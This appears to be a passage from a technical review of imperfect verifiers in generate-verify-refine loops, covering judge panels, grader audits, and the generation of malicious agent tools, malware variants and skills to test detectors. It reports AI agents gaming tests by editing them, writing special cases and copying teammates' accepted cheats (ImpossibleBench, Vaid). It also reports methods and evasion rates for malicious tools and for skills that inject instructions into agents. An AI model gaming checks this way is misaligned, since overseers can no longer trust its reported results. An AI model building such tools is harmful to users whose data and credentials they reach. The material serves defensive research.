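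One way to improve a verifier is to have several language models judge each candidate and take a majority vote. This works well only if the judges make different mistakes. Iyengar examined eight judges' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A judge picked at random accepted a wrong answer about half the time. If the judges had erred independently at that rate, about 15% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by six or more judges, but the actual share was a third.

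Extra votes can even lower the precision ceiling. Let T_k and F_k be the true and false acceptance rates for a majority of k votes. The ceiling with k votes is lower than with a single vote exactly when

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

Voting hurts if it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Suppose a judge approves 60% of wrong answers with probability 0.75 each, and the other 40% with probability 0.05 each. A single judge then accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, while a very large panel accepts nearly all of the first group and none of the second, or about 60% of wrong answers. If every judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers and rejects the rest, voting leaves that rate unchanged. With p = 0.4, voting then lowers the ceiling from 56% to 50%.

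| Change from one vote to nine | MATH-500 | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.052 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | × 1.026 | × 1.07 |
| Tasks on which the ceiling moved | Fell on 61% | Rose on 86% |
| Change in final success | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

The extra votes clearly helped on GPQA but mostly wasted money on MATH-500, where the average ceiling barely changed. The number of judges is therefore a poor measure of a panel's reliability, which depends on how often most of the judges accept the same wrong answer.

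### Stronger generators make more convincing mistakes

A verifier's false acceptance rate depends partly on which model wrote the programs. Iyengar measured the rate for programs by 17 models on HumanEval, using the original tests as the verifier. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across all 17 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and false acceptance was 0.97. This is plausibly because a strong model's wrong program is often nearly right and fails only on unusual inputs, which a small test suite tends to miss.

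This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models have more wrong programs among those accepted, because they measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, not the share of wrong programs that are accepted. Suppose that GPT-4o writes a correct program 90% of the time and Vicuna 10%, and that the tests accept every correct program. At the measured pass rates for wrong programs, about 3% of GPT-4o's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 12% of Vicuna's. GPT-4o's wrong programs pass more often, but it writes far fewer of them. It loses this advantage on very hard tasks. If GPT-4o solved only 2% of them and the tests still accepted 31% of its wrong programs, only 6% of its accepted programs would be correct, which would be its accuracy ceiling.

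Reward models, which give each answer a numerical score, showed a similar pattern on MATH-500. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more of the wrong answers from the larger of two Llama models. When Iyengar adjusted the pass mark so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, the difference disappeared. A suite of pass-or-fail tests has no pass mark to adjust, so a better generator may require better tests.

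### An audit of 28 defects

In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 defects they found in the hidden grading programs while building a benchmark called ReviveBench. The benchmark has 23 tasks in which agents repair old software or build engineering programs from a specification. Of the 28 defects, 24 caused correct work to be rejected and two caused wrong work to be accepted. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model.

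Several graders set tolerances that the method prescribed in the task could not meet. In another case, three models produced identical currency figures that differed from the reference answer because the reference used a scale factor missing from the specification.

One of the two false acceptances came from a rule that a solution had to pass 90% of its cases. The task had 13 circuit designs, so a solution could pass despite a proven error in one of them. The other, more serious false acceptance came from a task that asked for a program to simulate fluid flow. The grader accepted the program's own report of its numerical error. A 134-line program that simulated nothing could have earned full marks by evaluating formulas printed in the specification and reporting an error of zero. It failed only because one of its outputs had the wrong label. Liu and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim that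 relied on this task.

They recommend three checks: solve each task by the prescribed method to see whether it's possible to pass, investigate when independent candidates agree with one another but not with the reference, and recalculate any figure that a program reports about itself. Agreement among candidates doesn't prove the reference wrong. In one case, four candidates agreed on an area that differed from a correct reference because the grader had calculated areas by a different rule.

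An audit will probably find more false rejections than false acceptances, because an unexpected failure prompts an investigation, whereas a false pass looks like success. The ratio of 24 to 2 therefore does not show that false acceptances are rare. False rejections are also worse than the worked example suggests if the verifier rejects every correct program for a task. In that case t = 0, so a = 0, the ceiling is zero, and any program that passes must be wrong.

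### Error and exploitation

A faulty program can pass by accident because no test covers its fault. In exploitation, or reward hacking, the generator satisfies the check without fulfilling its purpose, for example by writing a function that recognises a test's input and returns the expected answer. The formula treats f as a constant, which is reasonable for accidents. But exploitation can increase f as the generator gets better at finding gaps in the check, or when it can't pass legitimately. The spread of "assume(false)" in AlphaVerus was an example of exploitation, as are trivial formal specifications.

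*Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) found that models adapted their code to visible tests even when told not to. Sometimes they copied material from the tests into places where it made no sense, and the program then failed other tests.

On ordinary tasks, it is hard to tell whether a model passed a faulty test by accident or by exploiting it. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed this difficulty in *ImpossibleBench* by changing tests to contradict the task description and telling models to follow the description, so any pass was a violation. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of impossible tasks based on real software repositories, but only 2.9% of a comparable set based on contest problems. To pass, models edited the tests, wrote special cases for them or tampered with how the program compared values.

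Letting models submit repeatedly with feedback raised the average cheating rate across all the models from 33% to 38% on one impossible version of the repository tasks, and average honest success on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. Giving models a way to stop and report a faulty task cut GPT-5's cheating on the impossible version from 54% to 9%, with a fairly small drop in performance on ordinary tasks. It reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less.

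### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) used tasks from ImpossibleBench to study what happens when agents see one another's work. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Every task had a visible test with a wrong expected answer, and the instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the problem.

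In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of earlier submissions, labelled "accepted" or "rejected". After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. One sentence stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests was also enough to prompt cheating. When agents had that sentence but saw no teammates' work, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

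Rejecting cheats only partly stopped agents from copying them. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats still cheated. According to Vaid, the "accepted" label may act as permission, and the record also gives agents a method that works when every honest solution has failed. Both seem to matter, because changing only the label changed the copying rate, but rejected cheats still spread.

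In networks of 256 agents without labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in these networks followed the rule. However, cheating did carry over to a new problem within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat and 82% copied an accepted one.

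These rates do not apply to every model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results show how readily cheating spreads, not how often it begins in practice.

Cheats can spread the same way in a loop with a single generator, since its prompts include earlier candidates. Vaid's results suggest keeping rejected cheats out of those prompts, though nobody has yet tested whether this stops the spread.

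### What the remedies cost

Hiding the tests is the most direct defence against exploitation. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, this cut successful cheating to near zero but also lowered performance on the original tasks. Making the tests readable but not editable restored that performance, but models could still write special cases for them. Hiding tests does less to prevent accidental overfitting. When Ahmed and colleagues returned only a pass or fail verdict, the number of repairs that passed the generated tests fell from 22 to 14, and the number that were correct fell from eight to six, so more than half of the accepted repairs were still wrong.

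Hidden tests cause false rejections when they demand something the task never mentioned. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a model write hidden tests for tasks taken from real programming sessions. To refine the tests, they required them to reject deliberately broken programs, each violating one requirement. They also had a separate model attempt the task without seeing the original solution, and the test writer revised the tests if their verdict on this attempt looked wrong.

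| Programs by | Tests | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | Accepted programs that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Initial | 68.0% | 8.1% | 16 of 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Refined | 34.0% | 24.3% | 33 of 42 |
| GPT-5.5 | Initial | 80.9% | 12.5% | 9 of 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | Refined | 48.9% | 30.0% | 24 of 36 |

(The last column follows from the rates that Lu and colleagues report.)

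For Terra, refinement halved the false rejections and tripled the false acceptances. The refined tests measure an agent's ability more fairly, but they aren't clearly a better filter for a dataset. They accepted more than twice as many programs, while the share of accepted programs that were correct fell slightly for Terra and rose slightly for GPT-5.5. The comparison covers only 30 tasks, all with tests that refinement had changed, and the correctness labels came from another model, GPT-6 Astra.

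Using separate models to generate and to judge helps to the extent that their mistakes differ. In the worked example with p = 0.02, requiring a program to pass two independent checks, each with t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, raises the ceiling from 28% to 88% and false rejections from 5% to about 10%. If half the wrong programs that pass the first check also pass the second, the ceiling reaches only 42%, with the same rate of false rejections. Catching blatant cheating may not require a different model, since Vaid's reviewer and workers both ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. But the language-model monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught only 42–65% of the cheating on repository tasks, compared with 86–89% on the simpler contest problems.

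A strict judge is especially harmful when the agent gets only one attempt. In Iyengar's data on software repair, an agent fixed 32.5% of issues in a single attempt. Requiring approval from a language-model judge lowered this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes. With four or more attempts, a strict judge became worthwhile.

Attacking a verifier can reveal faults before a generator finds them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) generates misleading answers and compares a verifier's verdicts on them with those of a stricter version. The stricter versions removed all the false acceptances that the attacks had found. For one existing maths checker, the stricter version did this by accepting fewer answer formats, so it may reject a correct answer in an unusual format. An attack can also fail to test the verifier. One checker of structured data accepted none of the misleading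 answers, but only because they were in the wrong format.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, trained a model to search for inputs on which two candidate programs give different outputs. For one contest problem, it found an input on which two officially accepted programs returned 159 and 167, and the second program was wrong. If a task has a single right answer, a disagreement proves that at least one program is wrong, so the search does not by itself reject correct programs. However, Ma and colleagues' selection method settles disagreements by majority vote, which can reject a correct program if most candidates share the same mistake. The method still improved selection on five contest benchmarks, raising accuracy on one from 33.2% to 46.4% with 64 candidates per problem.

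Human checks are the best way to measure a verifier's error rates. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (Reux, Acher and colleagues, 2026) studied loops that edit the code behind diagrams, where no exact test exists. Eight people rated 3,907 distinct results from the loops. The best automatic verifier scored 0.815 on F1, a measure that combines missed successes with false acceptances. The stronger generator, Gemini 3, gained more from accurate verdicts, which kept the loop from stopping too early, than from feedback.

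Checking a sample of programs by hand takes labour, but it causes no correct programs to be rejected if the sample is used only for measurement. The sample has to include rejected programs as well as accepted ones. If the verifier's precision is 28%, checking 100 accepted programs estimates it with a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, but doesn't show how many correct programs the verifier rejected. The sample also goes out of date when the generator changes, as the range from 1.5% to 31% on a single set of tests shows.

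## Generating malicious code to test detectors

When a loop generates malicious code, an automatic verifier checks that each program does its intended harm, and a separate detector then classifies the program as malicious or harmless. If the verifier wrongly accepts a harmless program and the detector correctly doesn't flag it, the result is counted as a missed detection. The reliability of a measured detection rate therefore depends partly on the verifier's accuracy.

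### Malicious tools for AI agents

In February 2026, Hu and colleagues presented MalTool, which they built to study malicious agent tools. Agents use tools for tasks such as sending an email or searching a database. Developers upload these tools to public platforms, one of which already listed more than 934,000. A tool runs with the agent's own permissions, so it can often reach the agent's stored memory, its reference documents and the user's passwords and access keys. Traditional malware often has to exploit a flaw to get in, but a malicious tool can run once a user installs it and an agent chooses it for a task.

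Earlier research had concentrated on those two steps, which depend largely on the tool's name and description. Hu and colleagues studied the tool's code, and their results show what a tool can do once an agent runs it, but not how often a whole attack would succeed.

They defined 13 behaviours and grouped them by the three traditional aims of computer security. Each behaviour had its own sandbox test, which used synthetic data and local servers instead of real ones.

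| Aim | Behaviours that violate it | Effects the sandbox looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality (keeping data private) | Sending the agent's data to an outside server, saving it in a local file, sending out local files, reading credentials, misusing credentials | Planted data arrived at a test server or file, or the tool read or used planted credentials |
| Integrity (keeping data correct) | Adding false records to the agent's memory, deleting files, deleting records, downloading an untrusted program | The test file or database changed as expected, or the test program arrived |
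| Availability (keeping the system usable) | Occupying the main processor, occupying the graphics processor, delaying responses, encrypting files | Processor use or running time passed a limit, or the test file became unreadable without its key |

A tool that passed its sandbox test then had to pass the AST novelty check, which used a threshold of 0.7. The loop ran until it had produced 100 tools for each behaviour, or 1,300 in all.

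### Success, attempts and cost

Hu and colleagues ran each accepted tool on ten fresh test cases, with new file contents or database records, for example, and counted it as a success only if it passed all ten. For comparison, they also skipped the verifier and accepted whatever a model wrote. The main experiments used three open models whose safety training other developers had weakened or removed.

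| Model | Success without verifier | Success with verifier | Attempts without feedback | Attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79% (38–100%) | 100% | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| Phi-4 | 56% (2–100%) | 100% | 13.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 66% (26–100%) | 100% | 8.5 | 2.4 |

(The figures are averages over the 13 behaviours, with the range in brackets. Attempts are per accepted tool.)

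The feedback helped with novelty by flagging when the model's last tool was too similar to an accepted one. A few hard cases inflate the average benefit, especially for Qwen, which needed 83 attempts per file-encryption tool without feedback and 6.6 with it. Qwen's median across the behaviours fell only from 1.9 attempts to 1.6. Phi-4, the weaker coder, benefited more broadly, with its median falling from 8.1 to 2.6.

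Four commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, also reached 100% success. They averaged 1.2 to 1.7 attempts and 1.3 to 3.3 US cents per accepted tool, so a set of 1,300 would cost $17 to $43. Hu and colleagues tested seven models with safety training in place, and it did not prevent any of them from generating the tools. With so few attempts per tool, the loop rarely repeats, and the verifier mainly confirms that the samples work.

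The 100% success rate partly reflects how the tools were chosen, because the verifier selects for the same quality that the researchers then measure. Fresh test cases reduce this problem by exposing tools that work only on their original input. But they use the same kind of check in the same kind of sandbox, so a tool that passed because of a flaw in the check would probably pass ten more times. Two behaviours, occupying the main processor and delaying responses, had no input to vary, so the second test repeated the first. Better evidence comes from a second dataset, described below, from which the researchers ran 130 tools by hand. All 130 showed the intended behaviour, which makes a failure rate above about 2% unlikely.

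The evidence that the novelty check mattered is weaker. Average similarity was 0.27 without the verifier, already far below the threshold of 0.7, and 0.17 with it. Without the check, only one of the 39 combinations of model and behaviour had an average above 0.7, though averages can hide near-copies. Hu and colleagues did not run any detector on the unverified tools, so their experiment cannot show whether greater variety changed the detection rates.

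### What the detectors caught

Hu and colleagues tested the detectors on three datasets. The first contained the 1,300 standalone tools. They made the second by inserting the malicious functions into real tools, which gave 5,727 samples that kept their advertised purpose. The third contained 4,846 real tools, presumed benign, from 1,147 code repositories.

VirusTotal, one of the six detectors, runs many antivirus engines. Bandit and Semgrep are the general static analysers that Pourleyli and colleagues used on vulnerable Python code. The other three, from Tencent, Cisco and AntGroup, use language models to inspect agent tools. A combined scanner raised an alarm whenever any of the six did.

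| Detector | Standalone tools missed | Embedded samples missed | Benign repositories flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 99.7% | 0% | 31% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% | 75% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% | 42% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 38% | 41% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 0.6% | 45% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% | 38% |
| Combined scanner | 26% | 8% | 66% | 81% |

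(The first three columns average the rates that Hu and colleagues report for each behaviour or category of tool. VirusTotal scanned only 1,300 of the embedded samples.)

The combined scanner's accuracy was 81%, but a scanner that flagged everything would score 86%, because the test contained 7,027 malicious samples and only 1,147 benign repositories. Balanced accuracy corrects for this imbalance by averaging the share of malicious samples caught and the share of benign repositories cleared. The combined scanner caught 89% and cleared 34%, for a balanced accuracy of 62%. Cisco's scanner had the highest balanced accuracy, 68%, although its ordinary accuracy was only 45%. The Tencent and AntGroup scanners scored 50% and 49%, no better than chance.

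The alarms do appear to be false. Two of the researchers inspected 200 of the supposedly benign tools that the combined scanner had flagged and found no explicit malicious behaviour. But 66% is a share of repositories, which contain about four tools each, so the share of individual tools that would trigger an alarm is probably lower. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, found a large gap of this kind on a public marketplace, where 19% of skills were flagged by at least one scanner but 46% of repositories contained a flagged skill.

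Surprisingly, the scanners missed fewer malicious functions inside real tools than alone. Hu and colleagues suggest that the surrounding code often triggers an alarm by itself, and that a malicious function may stand out more beside ordinary code. Semgrep's results fit the first explanation. It caught only 1% of the standalone tools, but flagged between 35% and 44% of the embedded samples for 12 of the 13 behaviours. The similar rates across behaviours suggest that Semgrep was mostly reacting to the host code.

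The same effect could explain most of the combined scanner's improvement. If it would have flagged 66% of the host tools anyway, then the malicious code triggered an alarm in about

(0.924 − 0.657) / (1 − 0.657) = 0.78

of the rest. That is close to the 74% it caught among the standalone tools. The calculation assumes that the hosts resemble the benign repositories, which is only roughly true because repositories with many tools supplied more of the hosts.

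### How much 1,300 samples can show

Cisco's scanner missed at most 7% of the standalone tools for four behaviours and at least 91% for the other nine. Its verdict depended almost entirely on the behaviour rather than on how the code was written, so the 100 variants of each behaviour gave little more information than one would have. The scanner's 70% miss rate would have a standard error of 1.3 percentage points if all 1,300 tools were independent, but the standard error is about 12 points if the 13 behaviours are a sample of what a malicious tool might do. Adding behaviours would therefore have improved this estimate far more than adding variants. The 5,727 embedded samples add no new behaviours, because they reuse the same 1,300 functions, each in four or five hosts.

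Some of the behaviours are malicious only in context. A tool counted as delaying responses if it ran for more than 60 seconds, and as occupying the processor if it kept processor use above 90% for more than five seconds. Converting a video can do both. Saving a tool's inputs in a local file is ordinary logging unless the tool has no need to keep them. These three behaviours and occupying the graphics processor account for 176 of the 332 standalone tools that the combined scanner missed. It missed 17% of the standalone tools with the other nine behaviours.

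A scanner that is given only a function's code may be unable to tell whether such an effect is legitimate. Embedded samples are a fairer test, because the scanner can compare the code with the tool's stated purpose. An email tool that also copies every message to an unknown server is suspicious even if each step looks normal. Hu and colleagues recommend checking code and description together in this way, but they didn't build or test such a check.

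They also did not test any detector that monitors a tool while it runs. Every accepted tool had produced a measurable effect in a sandbox, so a runtime monitor could in principle record all 13 behaviours. It would still have to distinguish them from legitimate activity, which is harder than checking for an effect the researchers expected.

### Rewriting existing malware

*LLMalMorph* (2025) used Codestral, an open language model with 22 billion parameters, to rewrite parts of the source code of ten Windows malware programs, producing 618 variants. This was only partly a generate-verify-refine loop, because a researcher corrected compilation errors by hand, which took 13.7 hours in total. The model also received no feedback from detectors or from tests of the variants' behaviour.

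The detection rate is the share of antivirus engines that flag a program. On VirusTotal, 449 of the 618 variants (73%) had a lower rate than the original, including any that just one fewer engine flagged. The average rate dropped from 72% to 41% for the simplest program and by 10 to 15 points for four others, but barely changed for three more. On average, 72% of engines still flagged variants of Dexter, a program that attacks payment terminals, down from 83% for the original.

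An older method that alters compiled malware without a language model gave similar results on the four programs compared. The language-model variants had a detection rate up to six points lower on three programs and slightly higher on the fourth. The comparison is rough because the older method produced only one variant per program, but it gives little evidence that the language model has a large advantage.

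The functional check compared each variant's calls to the operating system with the original's. A variant passed if at least 96% of the original sequence appeared in the same order, with extra calls allowed. The researchers chose this threshold after inspecting examples in a second sandbox. Among the variants with lower VirusTotal detection rates, an average of 52% passed across the ten original programs, with a range of 20% to 86%.

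Roughly half of the apparent successes may have lost some of the original function. The check can also be wrong in both directions, because two programs can make the same calls in the same order but act on different files, and a working variant can achieve the same effect through different calls. Without a test of whether each program still does what it was meant to do, a lower detection rate could mean that the malware is harder to recognise or that it no longer works properly.

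The results for machine-learning detectors are even narrower. Two of the three classifiers missed all ten original programs, so they could not be used to measure evasion, and the third detected four. The highest reported evasion rate, 91%, is for one type of rewriting applied to one program, the Babuk ransomware, and it includes variants without checking that they still worked. In the VirusTotal experiment, only 30% of the less-detected Babuk variants passed the functional check.

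### Building malware from a stated aim

*MalGEN* (Saha and Shukla, 2025) turns written descriptions of multi-stage attacks into executable programs. The system divides each attack into smaller tasks, has a language model write code for each one, then joins the pieces and packages the result. Saha and Shukla tested it on 120 descriptions with eight small open models, for both Windows and Linux, and it produced an executable for 977 of the 1,920 combinations (51%). When one model wrote the whole program at once, the success rate was 30%. Most of the 943 failures involved code that could not be built, missing software libraries or pieces that did not fit together, and the system had no automatic way to repair them.

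About 46% of the executables went undetected by every engine on VirusTotal. On average, fewer than 5% of engines flagged each program, a far lower rate than for the rewritten malware in *LLMalMorph*. One likely reason is that antivirus companies already knew the programs that *LLMalMorph* started from, whereas these files were new.

To test behaviour-based detection, Saha and Shukla also trained seven standard classifiers on records of the system calls that programs make when they run. The classifiers caught 84% to 93% of the malicious programs in ordinary test data, but only 63% to 76% of the generated ones.

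The study's weak point is its evidence that the programs are malicious. Saha and Shukla ran each program in a sandbox and used the reports to label the attack techniques it appeared to contain, but they did not test whether it achieved its stated aim. Every executable showed at least three categories of attack activity, though the packaging they all shared may have caused some of it. Running harmless programs packaged in the same way would have shown how many of these labels to expect without any attack code. The sandbox also had no outside network access, so the programs could not achieve some aims, such as sending stolen data to a server.

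This uncertainty could change the result considerably. If all the flagged programs were harmful but only half of the unflagged ones were, the antivirus engines would have missed 30% of the working malware, not 46%.

A stronger check compares each generated program with a real one. In *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*, Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to write malicious Windows scripts from descriptions of real ones. They ran each generated script and its real counterpart separately from the same starting state, then compared which of 198 rules for suspicious activity each one triggered. The best model's scripts triggered exactly the same rules as the real malware in 48.4% of 212 cases. The median overlap between the two sets of triggered rules was 84.5%.

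This gives every script its own standard of success, although the comparison misses any activity that no rule covers. The study by Pianese and colleagues therefore provides better evidence about function than the other two studies, but none about detection rates, because they did not test whether their scripts could evade detectors.

### When scanners disagree

Scanners from the same company can appear excellent or useless, depending on the settings and test data. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner for agent skills by counting its alerts, using a cut-off chosen on separate development data. Wang and colleagues tested a Cisco scanner with fixed settings on sources they had excluded from their own detector's training data.

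| Study | Malicious samples caught | Benign samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 73 of 80 (91%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |
| Hu and colleagues | 36% | 0.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2.5% | 1.1% |

These are different products or settings, so the table does not rank the studies or show that one of them is wrong. A claim such as "Cisco's scanner misses most malicious tools" means little without the settings and the test data. Changing the data alone can greatly alter a scanner's results. In *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), one detector's catch rate shifted by up to 66 percentage points. None of the scanners in the table combined a high catch rate with few false alarms. Another scanner that Wang and colleagues tested, SkillFortify, flagged 50% of the benign skills but only 25% of the malicious ones.

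Detection rates also depend on what counts as a detection. In *After the Party* (2026), three scanners disagreed on 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 skills that they all covered in one public registry. Most flags were for "suspicious" skills. VirusTotal labelled 4,643 skills suspicious and only 210 malicious, so its detection rate depends on whether a researcher counts both labels. Hu and colleagues counted a sample as detected if at least one VirusTotal engine called it malicious. *LLMalMorph* instead reports the share of engines that flag a program, so a program flagged by 30 of 70 engines has a detection rate of 43% there but would count as detected in Hu and colleagues' test.

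Scanners rarely agree in practice. Holzbauer and colleagues ran five on 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33. They also took a sample of 2,887 skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model analyser had flagged, and had a language model compare each one with the rest of its software project. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This is strong evidence that context can explain many alarms, but not that the other 2,872 skills were safe, because the model saw only part of each project and an attacker could make a project look legitimate.

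Detection tests also contain a far higher share of malware than a real marketplace does. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports 157 confirmed malicious skills among the 98,380 its search processed, or about 0.16%. The true share could be higher, since the search may have missed some. At 0.16%, the combined scanner would raise about 460 false alarms for every malicious skill it caught, if its error rates stayed the same. With its error rates from Hu and colleagues' test, Cisco's scanner would raise only about 11 false alarms per catch, but it would miss nearly two-thirds of the malicious skills.

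## Building datasets and training detectors

Researchers can collect malicious samples from real attacks or generate them. The choice affects a detector's measured performance and, if the detector learns from examples, what it can recognise. Collected samples are authentic, but many have doubtful labels or don't run, and a few attackers may account for most of the samples. A generate-verify-refine loop can help with each of these problems, but it introduces errors of its own.

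### What collected samples lack

Guo and colleagues gathered 703 malicious agent skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and two researchers checked each one. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) re-examined the collection in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*. After removing duplicates, they had 193 skills. They confirmed 148 as malicious, judged 19 benign, and found the other 26 either risky without ill intent or too unclear to classify.

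This disagreement is partly about definitions, because Yang and colleagues counted a skill as malicious only if it showed intent to harm the user. Even so, two careful reviews disagreed about nearly a quarter of the distinct skills. When Yang and colleagues applied the same definition to another public collection, they confirmed 95 of its 157 skills as malicious. Wang and colleagues merged 13 sources and found 34 skills labelled both malicious and benign.

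Collections of vulnerable code often lack working examples. Ram and colleagues describe the largest ones as sets of code changes labelled as security fixes, with no way to build the affected software or confirm that the flaw is exploitable. Some smaller collections include working exploits but cover a narrower range of vulnerabilities. ARVO, for example, contains only C and C++ projects, with the kinds of memory error that Google's automated testing service can find.

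Collected malware also lacks variety. In Guo and colleagues' collection, 86.3% of the skills tell the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite, and two accounts published 81% of them. In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 66,157 ClawHub skills from April 2026 and confirmed 627 as malicious. Two publishers were responsible for 552 of these. By mid-July, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in the registry. The contents of a collection can therefore depend heavily on when it was gathered and on the habits of two attackers.

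### Filling 108 categories

Guo and colleagues published MalSkillBench in June 2026 to cover attacks that are rare or absent in collected data. A skill contains both code and written instructions for an agent, so an attack can sit in either one or be split between them. The benchmark combines these three options with 15 harmful behaviours and several ways of placing an attack within a skill. Nine of the behaviours, such as stealing passwords, affect the computer. The other six, such as changing the agent's goal, affect the agent itself and work only through instructions. This gives

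(9 × 4) + (15 × 3) + (9 × 3) = 108

categories, where the three terms count attacks in code, in instructions and in both.

The generator was an open Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, which another developer had modified to remove its refusals. For each attempt, it received examples of known attacks from the relevant category and a popular benign skill to imitate. It then wrote a malicious skill and a list of the effects expected when the skill ran, such as contact with a particular server.

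The verifier worked in four steps:

1. A coding agent in a sandbox received an ordinary request that matched the skill's advertised purpose. Each run could last up to six minutes.
2. Software recorded the agent's answer and its use of files, processes and the network.
3. A set of rules searched this record for the expected effects.
4. A different language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether each expected behaviour had occurred and gave its confidence from 0 to 1.

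A skill passed if the rules found at least one expected effect or the judge confirmed one with a confidence of at least 0.7. After a rejection, the generator received the likely cause, any effects observed and a suggestion. It could retry up to three times.

| Location of the attack | Candidates | Accepted | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1,425 | 1,346 | 94.5% |
| Instructions | 1,714 | 1,300 | 75.8% |
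| Both | 618 | 568 | 91.9% |
| Total | 3,757 | 3,214 | 85.6% |

Malicious code leaves traces once it runs, whereas an instruction attack depends on how the agent responds. The yield was 88.2% for instructions to do something on the computer and 72.0% for instructions meant to change the agent's role, goals or answers.

Even these figures overstate how often instruction attacks worked, because the judge accepted an attack if the agent either obeyed it or recognised and refused it. Guo and colleagues reason that a refused skill still contains malicious content. Counting refusals is sensible for a test of detectors, but it makes "verified" a weaker label for instruction attacks than for code.

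An attack's success also depends on the agent that runs it. In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran constructed malicious skills in a sandbox containing a planted secret. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked the secret in 1 of 150 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12 of 236, though the two models ran partly different skills.

Two features of the MalSkillBench verifier make wrong acceptances more likely. The generator wrote the list of expected effects, so a harmless skill could pass if the list included an ordinary effect. The verifier also accepted a sample if either the rules or the judge approved it, so a mistake by either was enough to admit a bad sample. If the rules wrongly accepted 3% of failed attacks and the judge independently accepted 5%, the combined rate would be 1 − 0.97 × 0.95, or about 8%. Requiring both to accept a sample would lower the rate to 0.15% but would also reject more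 working attacks.

Two researchers examined 300 of the accepted samples, 100 for each location, and agreed that every one was malicious and in the right category. This makes an overall error rate above 1% unlikely, although the researchers saw the pipeline's labels and evidence, which may have influenced them.

The loop did not check generated skills for novelty. It varied the prompts instead, using each attack example only once and repeating benign skills only after all of them had been used. This seems to have prevented exact copies. Wang and colleagues counted 514 fewer distinct skills in the whole benchmark than the published total, and Yang and colleagues found 510 copies in the collected part alone, so nearly all the copies appear to be collected skills rather than generated ones. These counts don't rule out generated skills with similar structures.

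### Detectors change places

Guo and colleagues tested 12 detector configurations on the generated and collected skills, along with 27 samples from detectors' own test suites and 4,000 popular benign skills. The table shows four of the configurations.

| Detector | Collected skills caught | Other malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 87.9% | 7% | 0.1% |
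| Snyk Agent Scan | 77.2% | 18% | 2.1% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 98.2% | 92% | 36.6% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 74.0% | 89% | 15.5% |

(The third column follows from the totals that Guo and colleagues report. The generator wrote 99% of these skills.)

VirusTotal beats Tencent's detector on collected skills but misses nearly all the other malicious samples in the benchmark. Guo and colleagues report that its recall, the share of malicious samples caught, is 66 percentage points lower on the whole benchmark than on the collected skills. Because the whole benchmark includes the collected skills, the gap between them and the rest is larger, at about 81 points.

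VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the collected skills that deliver malware, but only 3 of the 18 that steal data and 3 of the 33 that steal credentials. The way the researchers collected the skills may have raised these detection rates. They started from public reports, including those from security companies, and then looked for other skills by the same accounts. Antivirus companies could have learned about many of these attacks from the same reports.

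A detector's recall in use depends on which attacks it meets:

recall = Σ (share of attacks with behaviour b) × (recall for behaviour b)

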